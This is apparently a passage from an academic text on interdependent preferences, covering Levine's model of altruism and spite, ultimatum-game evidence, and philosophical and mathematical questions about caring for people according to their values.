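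The second reason gives Ann a final preference, which she holds for its own sake. Suppose she gives a regard weight of 0.5 to anyone who shares her values and 0 to everyone else. A gift that raises the recipient's payoff by 4 is then worth 2 to her if it goes to Bo and nothing if it goes to Cy, whatever happens to the library. Because her utility now depends on Bo's values, the outcome has to include them. To find out which reason moves her, we can ask whether she would still favour Bo if he could not affect anything else she cares about.

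Economists make a similar distinction about reciprocity, the habit of returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm. In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, Sobel (2005) calls reciprocity instrumental when people reciprocate for later gain, and intrinsic when another person's conduct changes how much they value that person's welfare. His example is Paul, an executive who sabotages his company's files after his boss, Marsha, fires him. If Paul wants a reputation for being dangerous to cross, he needs people to know what he did, and he has less reason to do it the closer he is to retirement. If his reciprocity is intrinsic, his age shouldn't matter much, but it should matter whether Marsha had any choice about firing him. Sobel warns that a determined theorist can usually explain any single observation either way.

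Predicting how another person's values will affect events can be difficult. Suppose a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier gets 0 instead of 1, and Bo adds some fraction of Ann's payoff to his own. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) examines the equilibrium in which both players randomise, each cooperating just often enough to leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If Bo's weight for Ann is 0.5, she cooperates with probability 2/3. If his weight rises to 0.75, her probability falls to 2/7, because a kinder Bo is willing to cooperate even when she is less likely to. In this equilibrium, giving more weight to the other player's payoff makes that player less likely to cooperate whenever a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than she gains by defecting on a cooperator.

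Ann's final preference also has the odd implication that if Bo is miserable, she should hope he doesn't share her values. Suppose his payoff is −4. His misery lowers her utility by 2 if he shares her values, but has no effect on it otherwise. She could avoid this implication by also caring that he shares her values, however he fares, but she could have either preference without the other.

When the weight Ann gives Bo's payoffs depends on his values, the zero of his scale also matters. With a fixed weight, adding 10 to all of Bo's payoffs raises Ann's utility by the same amount in every outcome, so it changes none of her choices. With a weight that depends on his values, the same change adds 5 to her utility in outcomes where he shares her values and nothing in the others, so it can change her choices. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero for Bo's scale as well as a unit.

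### Levine's formula

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a simple rule for weights that depend on the other person's preferences. Each player i has a basic coefficient $a_i$ between −1 and 1. It is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one. This coefficient is the player's type, the game theorist's word for a full description of someone's private characteristics. Each player tries to maximise

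$$v_i=u_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\,u_j,$$

where u is the money a player receives. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the other player's coefficient matters. If λ is 0, a player gives everyone the same weight.

Levine settled on a λ of 0.45 and coefficients of 0.29 for altruists, −0.22 for "normal" players and −0.9 for spiteful ones. An altruist's weight for a normal player is then (0.29 − 0.45 × 0.22)/1.45, or about 0.13. The table gives all nine weights.

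| Weight given by | To an altruist | To a normal player | To a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altruist | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| A normal player | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| A spiteful player | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Suppose Ann is an altruist and Bo is normal. Her weight for him is 0.13 and his for her is −0.06. In Levine's model, each weight depends on the other player's basic coefficient, which is fixed before they meet. If each weight depended on the other player's weight instead, Ann and Bo would have to solve for both weights together, as a fixed point. The weights also multiply the other player's money, not their total utility v, so Ann and Bo can each work out their utility in one step. Nothing a player does in Levine's games changes anybody's type, so the choice of a zero doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

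Levine's players all give altruists the highest weight and spiteful players the lowest. An altruist therefore favours people like herself, but a spiteful player is more hostile to other spiteful players than to anyone else. So the players care about other people's values, but they favour altruists rather than people whose values resemble their own. To favour people with similar values, a weight would have to depend on the distance between two people's values, perhaps using a measure such as EPIC.

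### The ultimatum game

Levine fitted his model to an experiment in which Alvin Roth and colleagues had people in four countries play the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, which Levine scaled to $10. If the responder accepts the demand, she gets the rest. If she rejects it, both players get nothing. If everyone cared only about money, responders would accept anything above zero and proposers would demand at least $9.95.

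Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when players had learned the game, and sorted the 130 demands into three groups:

| Demand | Number | Share of demands | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 37 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 67 | 52% | 82% |
| $6.75 or more, treated as $7 | 26 | 20% | 65% |

He assumed that altruists made the lowest demands, normal players the middle ones and spiteful players the highest, which gives the proportions of the three types. Responders come from the same population, so the spiteful 20 percent can account for the rejections of $6 demands. But more than a third of responders rejected $7 demands, so some normal players must have rejected them while others accepted. A normal player must therefore be indifferent between accepting and rejecting $7. Accepting gives her $3 and the proposer $7, so her weight w for the proposer must satisfy 3 + 7w = 0, which gives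 w = −3/7.

If λ is 0, she has this weight for everybody, and her behaviour as a proposer no longer makes sense. Demanding $6 is worth $3.43 to her once she allows for rejections and her dislike of the other player's gains, and demanding $7 is worth $3.71. Someone spiteful enough to reject $3 should therefore demand $7, but by assumption she demanded $6.

If λ is above 0, she can be harsh to a greedy proposer and milder to others. When λ is 0.45, her weight is −0.43 for a spiteful proposer but only about −0.16 for the kinder-than-average people who would accept her $6 demand. Demanding $6 is then worth about $4.27 to her and demanding $7 about $4.25, so she narrowly prefers to demand $6.

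Levine proved that λ must lie between 0.222 and 0.584 for the model to match these data. The spiteful coefficient must be below −0.73, and the normal one between −0.301 and −0.095. The altruists' coefficient is barely constrained, since values from 0.1 to 0.9 all fit. The fit is also weak evidence for the model, because Levine chose three types to match three groups of demands and took the types' proportions from the same demands. The parameters he adopted also permit two other equilibria, one in which everybody demands $7 and one in which everybody demands $8.

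### What an act reveals

In Levine's model, how much a normal responder values an offer depends on what she infers from it about the proposer. When an offer gives her $3 and the proposer $7, accepting is worth about $2.57 to her if she thinks the proposer is an altruist, $1.46 if she thinks he is normal, and roughly nothing if she thinks he is spiteful. Only spiteful players demand $7 in this equilibrium, so she concludes from that demand that the proposer is spiteful.

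A player therefore has to consider how others will interpret an act as well as its direct effects. By demanding less, Bo may change how much Ann cares about what happens to him, even though his own values stay the same. An altruistic proposer also knows that the people who accept a large demand are likely to be altruists, so she is more reluctant to take the money from them.

If everyone demands $7, as in one of the other equilibria, Ann learns nothing about Bo from the demand and can only give Bo the weight she would give an average stranger. The same is true if a computer picks the demand at random. Levine's numbers imply that only the spiteful 20 percent would then reject a $7 demand, compared with 35 percent when a person makes it.

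### Taking the estimates to other games

Levine tested the estimates on a game in which two players take turns to claim a pot of money or pass. A player who takes the pot gets 80 percent of it and leaves 20 percent for the other. Passing doubles the pot and gives the other player the next turn, until the game ends after at most four moves. If the second player passes at the last move, she gets $1.60 instead of $3.20 and the first player gets $6.40 instead of $0.80. If both players were selfish and knew it, the first would take the pot immediately. In an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, only 8 percent of first players did, and 18 percent of the second players who reached the last move gave money away by passing.

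Levine filled the gap in his estimates by assuming that the altruists were indifferent at that last move. Then 3.20 + 0.80a = 1.60 + 6.40a, so their coefficient is 2/7, or about 0.29. He had no free parameters left to fit the earlier moves.

He measured error by how much players lost by departing from the model's best move, given how others played. He put the average at about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with 14.5 cents for a model in which everyone is selfish. (The losses and frequencies he lists come to about 2.2 cents for his own model, which is still far less.) The selfish model does badly because enough people give money away at the end that even a selfish player should pass until then.

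The model fits less well in a public goods game that Mark Isaac and James Walker ran. Each player could keep her tokens or put them in a common pool that paid every player a fixed return per token. Under the model, an altruist contributes if her coefficient is above a threshold that depends on the return and the size of the group.

| Return per token | Players | Threshold | Predicted to contribute | Observed |
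|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.47 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.26 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.15 | 28% | 24% |

(Levine's printed thresholds are about 0.09 lower because they leave out one term of his formula, but they lead to the same predictions.)

The model's predictions are close to the total contributions but don't match how individuals behaved. The model requires people to contribute all their tokens or none, but most contributors gave only some. Each observed percentage is the share of people who would have had to give everything to produce the same total. The groups also stayed together from round to round, so players may have been reacting to each other's earlier choices.

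Levine also had to explain why selfish models work well in markets if people care so much about one another. In another of Roth's experiments, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller, and the price soon rose to $9.95 or $10. A spiteful buyer can't prevent the sale by bidding low, because another buyer gets the object and the other players together still gain $10. As long as the others' bids don't depend on how altruistic they are, and the seller always sells, a buyer's altruism or spite doesn't affect which bid is best for him.

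Levine acknowledged that some experiments don't fit his model. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of her money to give another, who has no say. Players in Levine's model would give nothing, because they all value their own dollar above someone else's, but real players do give. In a single-round, four-player public goods game, John Van Huyck and colleagues saw very little spite, even though participants could harm one another.

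### Rotemberg's objection

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that Levine's estimates imply that most people are spiteful. Levine's normal and spiteful types together make up 72 percent of his estimated population. By his formula, a normal player would pay up to 22 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar, and a spiteful one up to 69 cents. (Rotemberg says 25 and 95 cents, which is more than the formula implies.) If people were like this, Rotemberg argues, there would be far more vandalism, since the police can't watch everyone.

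He also cites experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which 73 percent of subjects gave up 100 units so that another person could gain 400. Even Levine's altruists would refuse, because they value 400 units for an average stranger at only about 53 of their own. Almost all of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose 20 for themselves and 80 for another player over nothing for both, whereas Levine's spiteful players would have chosen nothing for both.

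Rotemberg proposes instead that most people are mildly altruistic and expect others to be too. If someone's conduct shows less altruism than an acceptable minimum, they become angry and enjoy harming him. Showing more than the minimum has a much smaller effect. In this model, a person can reject a greedy demand without wishing strangers ill. The model also explains why people give in the dictator game, and it is closer to Ann's original preference, since she cares about Bo only if he meets a condition.

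In several experiments, proposers who demanded more than half earned less on average than those who asked for an even split, because responders rejected so many of their demands. Levine can attribute those demands to spite. Under the alternative, Rotemberg has to suppose that some proposers like taking risks, and he admits that the evidence on this is mixed.

There is also some evidence that spite is real. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes acts that harm both parties as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. Levine himself suggested that apparent spite may be competitiveness, a wish to do better than one's opponents. That would weaken the argument from vandalism, since a competitive person has little reason to slash a stranger's tyres. But it would also mean that −0.9 measures something about two-player games rather than how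 much one person values another's welfare.

### Later experiments

Several later experiments support the idea that how payoffs came about can affect whether people find them acceptable. In one that Sobel describes, some proposers could choose only between keeping 80 percent and keeping 20 percent, while others could also choose an even split. Responders were more likely to reject an offer of 20 percent when the proposer could have split the money evenly. Levine's model can explain this. If the only alternative to keeping 80 is keeping 20, proposers of every type will keep 80, so responders learn nothing about the proposer's type. When an even split is available, altruists may choose it, so keeping 80 is a sign of spite.

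James Cox found a similar pattern with generosity. One player could send money to another, who received three times the amount and could return any part of it. In a second version, the experimenters imposed the same transfers. People returned more when the sender had chosen the transfer, especially if it was large.

These results don't show whether people respond to what an act reveals about someone's character or to the intention behind the act. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) call the role of intentions the most controversial question in modelling fairness. The two explanations make different predictions when Ann already knows Bo well. Suppose he has been generous for years and then, once, keeps 80 percent when he could have split the money evenly. If only his character matters, she should hardly mind, because one lapse says little about it. If his intention matters, she may reject the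 offer even if she is sure of his character.

Models based on intentions also have problems. Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, tested two leading models of reciprocity on nearly 500 people in twelve small ultimatum games. One model measures kindness by comparing an offer with a reference amount, and the other by comparing it with the alternatives the proposer had. People's behaviour differed considerably from the predictions of both models.

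### Whether such preferences could evolve

Levine left open why people have preferences like these. In evolutionary models, people inherit their preferences, which determine what they do, and the results determine whose preferences spread. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews three decades of this work. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan found that many kinds of reciprocal preference could survive evolutionary pressure, and they conjectured that fewer would survive if these preferences had to compete with one another.

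*Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) starts from Levine's finding and tests this conjecture by simulating agents with different reciprocal preferences as they compete in a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperation but not sufficient. In some runs, the agents raced for what Danielson calls the "moral high ground". In others, their preferences changed in unstable cycles, or hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

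This result gives less reason to hope that Ann's kind of preference would lead a population to settle into mutual care. It also casts some doubt on Levine's distribution of types, because a population that cycles has no fixed proportions to estimate. But the result depends on the simulation's rules, which people may not follow.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that evolution may give an agent a general concern for others because a separate habit for each kind of encounter may be too complex. An agent that meets many different situations may do better using a single utility function that includes other people in all of them.

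### Preferences that shouldn't count

Even if many people are spiteful, that doesn't mean anyone should help them satisfy their spite. Suppose Bo's utility function gives Cy's payoff a weight of −0.9. Taking £1 from Cy lowers Cy's payoff by 1 and raises Bo's utility by 0.9, so the total falls by 0.1. But if two people feel as Bo does, the total rises by 0.8. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's whole utility would then have to approve of robbing Cy to please them.

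The economist John Harsanyi defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that we give weight to other people's preferences because we feel goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards Bo can't oblige us to help him hurt Cy. Harsanyi still counted someone like Bo as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality.

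The best reply to Harsanyi is that goodwill doesn't determine which preferences are hostile. A responder who turns down $3 from a greedy proposer probably feels resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list, but if nobody ever rejected such offers, proposers could demand nearly everything. Harsanyi could answer that she is free to reject the offer, but that he won't count her satisfaction in doing so. He can still count the money that later responders receive because proposers have learned to be careful.

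That answer seems right, but it doesn't show where hostility begins. Levine's altruist gives a spiteful person a weight of −0.08, which is mild ill will. If λ were below about 0.32 and the coefficients stayed the same, her weight for him would be positive. It would be strange if an altruist's feelings lost their moral standing exactly when that weight turned negative.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He argued that a government that treats people as equals shouldn't count external preferences, even kind ones. Suppose 40 people want a swimming pool for themselves, 50 want a theatre, and 20 never swim but want the pool because they admire swimmers. Counting the admirers gives the pool a majority of 60 to 50. Dworkin considered this a form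 of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from somebody else's preference that he succeed. Harsanyi later adopted this wider exclusion.

H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice. The swimmers' preferences count once and the admirers' count once, and ignoring the admirers would mean their preferences didn't count at all. This is a strong answer to the charge of double counting, but it doesn't resolve Dworkin's worry about equality, because people whom nobody admires still end up with less. Dworkin's remedy, however, also discards a parent's wish that her child do well and a citizen's wish that strangers get a fair trial. He also conceded that the two kinds of preference are often hard to separate. For example, a student's preference about who sits beside him affects his own enjoyment, but it may exist only because he thinks some people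 don't deserve a place.

Ann's value-dependent preference is external, since it concerns how well people with certain values should fare. Dworkin would therefore have the government ignore it, whether it makes her generous or mean, though she could still spend her own money as she likes. Harsanyi's original rule is more lenient, because favouring people who share her values isn't hostile as long as she gives no one a negative weight.

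### Benevolence towards an agent with alien values

Some preferences are neither malicious nor about other people but still seem pointless to anyone who doesn't have them. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose Bo is this man and Ann wants to help him. She could help him on his own terms by buying him a lawn, or on hers by paying for music lessons.

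If Ann pays for the music lessons, Bo will wish she had bought the lawn instead, and he may go on wishing it however carefully he thinks about it. Ann could answer that music is really better for him. That answer can be right only if there are facts about what is good for people that don't depend on anyone's preferences. If there are no such facts, the lessons reflect Ann's preferences about how Bo should live, and her kindness begins to look like imposing them on him.

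Helping people entirely on their own terms avoids this, but it has no natural limit. Suppose there are many machines that want only paperclips and feel nothing when they don't get them. Even if Ann gives each machine a weight of 0.001, a paperclip that 10,000 of them want adds 10 to her utility, as much as her library. With enough machines, she would have to stop funding hospitals and make paperclips instead. She might reply that only agents with feelings count. This is plausible, but it means that having a preference isn't enough to make it count, and Ann must decide what else about an agent matters. Restricting her concern to agents with feelings also doesn't help with Bo, since he enjoys his counting.

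As a compromise, Ann can give Bo the things he wants that she also thinks are worth having. If he would rather have the lawn but would also enjoy an afternoon in the park with her, she can give him the afternoon. He is then better off by his own standards than if she had done nothing, so no one can accuse her of forcing anything on him. He could still complain that she used her own standards to choose which of his wishes to grant.

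This compromise also makes Ann partial. Even if her regard weights are equal for everyone, she will do more for people whose wishes overlap with her own.

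## When preferences about preferences have a consistent solution

Levine's players respond to each other's fixed coefficients, but Ann responds to Bo's regard for her, which may depend in turn on hers for him. The simplest way to write this down is to let each regard weight depend on the other. If Ann gives Bo the weight $w_A$ and he gives her $w_B$, then

$$w_A=a_A+\lambda w_B,\qquad w_B=a_B+\lambda w_A.$$

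Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are basic coefficients like those in Levine's model, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly each person responds to the other's regard. Putting the second equation into the first gives $w_A=a_A+\lambda a_B+\lambda^2 w_A$, and so

$$w_A=\frac{a_A+\lambda a_B}{1-\lambda^2},$$

and the same for Bo with the letters exchanged.

Suppose Ann is one of Levine's altruists, with a coefficient of 0.29, and Bo is spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.9. If λ is 0.45, Ann's weight for Bo is (0.29 − 0.405)/0.7975, or about −0.14, and Bo's weight for Ann is about −0.96. Levine's own formula gives −0.08 and −0.53. The new weights are more negative because each person's ill will now increases the other's, which in turn increases their own. This feedback multiplies both of Levine's weights by 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.8.

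This difference disappears if each person's weight is an average of her own coefficient and the other's weight, so that $w_A=(1-\lambda)a_A+\lambda w_B$. The solution is then Levine's formula. His estimates therefore fit two accounts. A player may respond to what kind of person she is dealing with, or to how that person feels about her. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change Bo's regard for Ann without changing his character, for example by telling him a lie about her, and then see whether Ann's regard for him changed when she learned that his had.

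Consistent weights don't guarantee consistent utilities. Two spiteful people who follow the original equations give each other weights of −0.9/0.55, or about −1.6. These weights work if they multiply money, as Levine's do. But if they multiply the other person's whole utility, the two utilities no longer form a coherent system, because the product of the weights is too large, at about 2.7. The averaging version avoids this because its weights are averages of numbers between −1 and 1, so they stay in that range.

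### Thresholds

Regard doesn't always vary smoothly. In its simplest form, Ann's rule is to care about Bo if and only if he cares about her, which allows only two weights, say 0 and ½. The table shows whether each pair of weights is consistent for the two versions of Bo from the original example, one who follows Ann's rule and one who does the opposite of whatever she does.

| Ann's weight and Bo's | Bo matches Ann | Bo does the opposite |
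|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | Consistent | Bo switches to 0 |
| ½ and 0 | Each has a reason to switch | Ann switches to 0 |
| 0 and 0 | Consistent | Bo switches to ½ |
| 0 and ½ | Each has a reason to switch | Ann switches to ½ |

With the contrary Bo, each row leads to the next, and the last row leads back to the first. With the matching Bo, timing can determine which of the two solutions they reach. When Ann starts at ½ and Bo at 0, both end at 0 if she reacts first and at ½ if he reacts first. If they always react simultaneously, they swap weights forever.

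Economists have studied adjustment of this kind for preferences in general. Reiter (2001), in *Interdependent Preferences and Groups of Agents*, repeatedly applies a rule that turns everyone's current preferences into their next ones, and gives conditions under which some set of preferences is left unchanged. Fershtman and Segal, in *Preferences and Social Influence*, distinguish core preferences, which never change, from behavioural preferences, on which a person acts. A person's behavioural preferences depend on their core preferences and on other people's behavioural preferences. The coefficient $a_A$ corresponds to a core preference and $w_A$ to a behavioural one. In the threshold example, neither Ann nor a matching Bo has a core preference about the other, so nothing in them favours either solution.

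### What continuity provides

Ann and the contrary Bo have a consistent solution if their weights on each other can take any value from 0 to ½. If Ann gives Bo the same weight he gives her, and Bo gives Ann ½ minus the weight she gives him, then a weight of ¼ each is consistent.

This is a case of a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. It applies to any set of points that is closed (it includes its edges), bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). A continuous rule that sends every point of such a set to a point of the same set leaves at least one point where it was. The possible pairs of weights form a square, which meets these conditions. For a single number, a graph is enough to prove the theorem. Bo responds to Ann's weight and Ann responds to his, so we can plot the weight she ends with against the weight she started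 with. The two are equal on the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so if it has no breaks it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The threshold rules fail because they allow only 0 and ½, and a set of two separate points isn't convex. Allowing weights in between doesn't help if the rules still jump. Boundedness also matters, because if Ann and Bo each want to give the other 0.1 more than they receive, their weights rise without limit.

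Brouwer's theorem doesn't limit the number of solutions. Let x be Ann's regard for Bo as a fraction of the most she could give, and y his regard for her. Suppose each of them responds to the other by a smooth version of the matching rule:

$$x=3y^2-2y^3,\qquad y=3x^2-2x^3.$$

Someone who receives 0.2 returns about 0.1, and someone who receives 0.8 returns about 0.9. The equations have three solutions, in which both fractions are 0, 0.5 or 1. The solution at 0.5 is unstable. If both fractions rise from 0.5 to 0.51, they next become 0.515, then about 0.522, and Ann and Bo drift towards full regard. If both fractions fall slightly below 0.5, Ann and Bo drift towards no regard.

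As with utilities, the solution is sure to be unique if a change in one person's regard always produces a change in the other's that is smaller by at least some fixed factor. The linear rule with a λ of 0.45 meets this condition. The smooth matching rule doesn't, because around the middle a change of 0.01 in one person's regard produces a change of 0.015 in the other's.

Nor does Brouwer's theorem guarantee that anybody will arrive at a solution. If Bo takes the smooth rule and does the opposite, so that $y=1-3x^2+2x^3$, the only consistent pair is ½ and ½. But from any other pair close by, repeated adjustment carries them further away, and they end up going round almost the same cycle as before. (Game theorists also get halfway solutions by letting agents randomise, but then the half is a probability and not a lukewarm feeling.)

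Alfred Tarski proved that a solution exists even if people's responses are discontinuous, as long as every response is increasing, meaning that nobody ever cares less because others care more. There is always one solution in which everybody's regard is the lowest it is in any solution, and one in which everybody's is the highest. If everyone in a village follows Ann's matching rule, these are universal indifference and universal care.

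### Why there is no set of all types

So far Ann has responded to a single number. If she cares about Bo's values as a whole, her preference should be defined on his type. But his type includes his own preferences about types, which creates a problem of size.

Suppose that in the set of all types, each type approves of some types and not others, and every possible pattern of approval belongs to some type. One possible pattern is to approve of exactly those types that don't approve of themselves. If a type with this pattern approves of itself, then it doesn't approve of itself, and if it doesn't, then it does. So no such type can exist, and the set can't include every possible pattern of approval.

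Adding more types doesn't help. Three types allow eight patterns of approval, and eight types allow 256. Georg Cantor proved that any set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members, so the patterns always outnumber the types. A preference over the types in a given set can exist, but no set can contain a separate type for every preference over its own members.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, encounter the same circularity when they extend a model of evolving preferences to utility functions that depend on the opponent's type as well as on both players' actions. Labels can avoid this. The modeller fixes a list of labels in advance, say "red" and "blue", and defines a type as a label plus a rule that gives a weight to each label. If the weights are 0 or ½, there are four possible rules and so eight types. Each type refers only to labels, not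 to other types, so the list of types is complete and the definition isn't circular. But Ann can no longer treat two people with the same label differently. She can favour reds, but not just the reds who favour blues, unless the modeller gives them a label of their own.

An impostor can also disguise its preferences. In Heller and Mohlin's main model, where utility depends only on actions, a type consists of a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels are costly but give players a chance of deceiving those at lower levels. A successful deceiver sees the other player's preferences and can make her believe whatever he likes about what he will do. When deception fails, both players see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin show that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everybody plays an outcome that maximises the sum of the payoffs. If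 players can also punish, such an outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who breaks mutual cooperation gains 1. Suppose there is one higher level worth considering, and using it means a loss of 0.3. If a player who uses it deceives people half the time, the loss per successful deception is 0.6, which is less than the gain, so cooperation isn't stable. If the deception works one time in five, the loss per success is 1.5 and cooperation survives. These results assume that two equally sophisticated players see each other's preferences perfectly, which people can't do and Ann certainly can't do with Bo.

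Besides using labels, a theorist can restrict which preferences over types to allow. A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is fixed by its values at the fractions, so there are only as many such functions as there are real numbers. If preferences have to be continuous, then, an infinite set of types can be large enough to include them all. Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee (2016), in *Universal Interactive Preferences*, prove that a universal space of preference types exists under a weaker condition. Roughly, some collection of continuous measures of value has to determine the preference, but the preference can itself be discontinuous. For example, someone might rank options by one measure and use another only to break ties.

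### Describing people in rounds

We can also describe Bo's type without circularity by starting with whatever doesn't depend on anyone else's type and adding the rest in rounds. For example, there could be four personalities. An altruist gives everyone a weight of ½, and an egoist gives everyone 0. A friendly reciprocator gives ½ to everyone except egoists, and a wary reciprocator gives ½ only to altruists. The reciprocators' descriptions mention other types, but two rounds are enough to replace those mentions.

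In the first round, an observer records only which weights a person gives, not who receives them. In the next round, the observer records the weight the person gives to people with each first-round description.

| Personality | Round 1 | To people who always give ½ | To people who always give 0 | To people who give either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Always ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Egoist | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
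| Friendly reciprocator | Either | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Wary reciprocator | Either | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The first round can't tell the two reciprocators apart, but the next one can. A larger cast might need more rounds.

These descriptions also settle which solution of the matching rule applies. In a village of altruists, egoists and friendly reciprocators, the friendly reciprocators care about exactly those people who care about them. Wary reciprocators in their place would do the same, although they wouldn't care about one another. Both kinds obey the rule "care about those who care about you", which had two solutions when Ann and Bo met. Each solution now corresponds to a different personality, so Ann's and Bo's personalities determine whether they care about each other.

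Some types remain indistinguishable however many rounds the observer adds. Suppose reds give ½ to reds and 0 to blues, while blues give ½ to blues and 0 to reds. If people wear their colour, the observer can start with that. But if "red" and "blue" are only names for two personalities, the first round records only that each person could be either type. The next records only that each person may give ½ or 0 to people who could be either type, and so on without end. The same problem arises if Ann's only value is to care about people who share her values. She may have either of two such personalities, but her values contain nothing for Bo to share. If she also values truthfulness, the observer can start with that.

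Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, provide a general framework for modelling people who care about one another's intentions. They had been developing it since their 2005 working paper, *The Canonical Type Space of Interdependent Preferences*. A behavioural type describes a person's observable characteristics and her personality. They define a canonical space of these types and a condition that identifies which collections of types are equivalent to part of it. The canonical descriptions need some such condition to avoid circularity, because a modeller can easily write down types, like the invisible reds and blues, that differ only in name.

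Gul and Pesendorfer also develop a model of reciprocity that separates strategic generosity from true generosity. Sobel's distinction between instrumental and intrinsic reciprocity, described earlier, is similar, but here the difference is in the giver's type. An egoist may give Ann a present because she treats apparent altruists well, and an altruist may give her the same present because he wants her to have it. The two types still differ in what they would do for somebody who could never respond.

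### What choices reveal about a type

Economists usually count a difference in preferences as real only if it could show up in somebody's choices. In *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2009) ask which differences between types could show up in choices when people's preferences depend on one another's. Their answer is also a hierarchy. The first level contains an agent's preferences when she knows nothing about the other person's. The second contains her preferences conditional on the other person's first-level preferences, and so on.

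In their main example, an object is worth either 0 or 90 to both Ann and Bo, with equal probability. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three. Ann would pay up to 60 for the object (2/3 × 90) if her clue indicates that it is worth 90, and up to 30 if her clue indicates that it is worth 0. An observer who offered her the object on its own could learn only these maximum prices.

The observer can learn more by making the offer to Ann depend on what Bo would pay. Suppose Ann's clue is good, and she gets the object only if Bo would pay 30 for it, meaning that his clue is bad. She gives this a probability of 4/9. In that case the two clues cancel out and the object is worth 45, so the offer is worth 4/9 × 45, or 20, to her. An offer that holds only if Bo would pay 60 is worth 5/9 × 72, or 40.

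In the 2010 version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues prove that two types have different hierarchies exactly when there is some game in which no action is an equilibrium choice for both. The hierarchy also avoids the problem of size, because the preferences at each level must satisfy a continuity condition as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence.

The result means that an observer may be unable to tell from Ann's choices whether she cares about Bo. In the example, Ann values the object more when Bo does because his opinion is evidence about what it is worth. Suppose instead that his opinion gives her no such evidence, but for personal reasons the object is worth 80 to her if he is keen and 40 if he isn't. If she thinks he is equally likely to be keen or not, her conditional offers are worth ½ × 80 and ½ × 40, which are again 40 and 20. If Bo's numbers change in the same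 way, no choice in a static game, where everyone moves at once, can distinguish the Ann who learns from Bo from the Ann whose tastes follow his. Bolker's theorem shows that an observer has the same difficulty separating beliefs from desires when Ann is alone.

Even two types with the same hierarchy may behave differently. Bergemann and colleagues change the example so that the object is worth an extra 30 to anyone with a bad clue. Everyone would now pay 60 for it, whatever their clue, so learning what Bo would pay reveals nothing and the hierarchies are identical. But the types can still act differently in a game where a player can opt out, or can pay a fee of 1 to opt in and, if the other player has opted out, buy the object for another 72. In one equilibrium, players with bad clues opt in and players with good clues opt out. When Ann has a bad clue and Bo a good one, the object is worth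 75 to her, and this happens often enough to cover the fee. In another equilibrium everybody opts out, so the two types do have an action in common, as the theorem requires.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that Gul and Pesendorfer's types make finer distinctions than these, because they include how someone would feel about people she is certain she will never meet. Suppose Ann is sure that Bo isn't spiteful. Gul and Pesendorfer still include her feelings about a spiteful Bo in her type, but no equilibrium of a static game could reveal those feelings. The coarser description is suitable for an economist who can observe only Ann's choices, but the finer one is better for describing what she values. She can prefer a Bo who shares her values to one who doesn't, even when she is certain which one she has.

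### Utility that depends on beliefs

People also care about what others believe, and not only about what they value. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti founded psychological game theory in 1989 to study such motives. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended it to beliefs that change during play and to other people's beliefs. One of their characters, Abi, feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than she thinks he expects. If her wealth is w, her tip is m, and she thinks he expects μ, her utility is

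$$w-m-2\max(\mu-m,\,0).$$

Each dollar she holds back below μ saves her 1 but adds 2 in guilt, so she tips exactly μ. Any tip she can afford, including zero, is therefore a fixed point. For example, if both of them expect 3, she gives 3.

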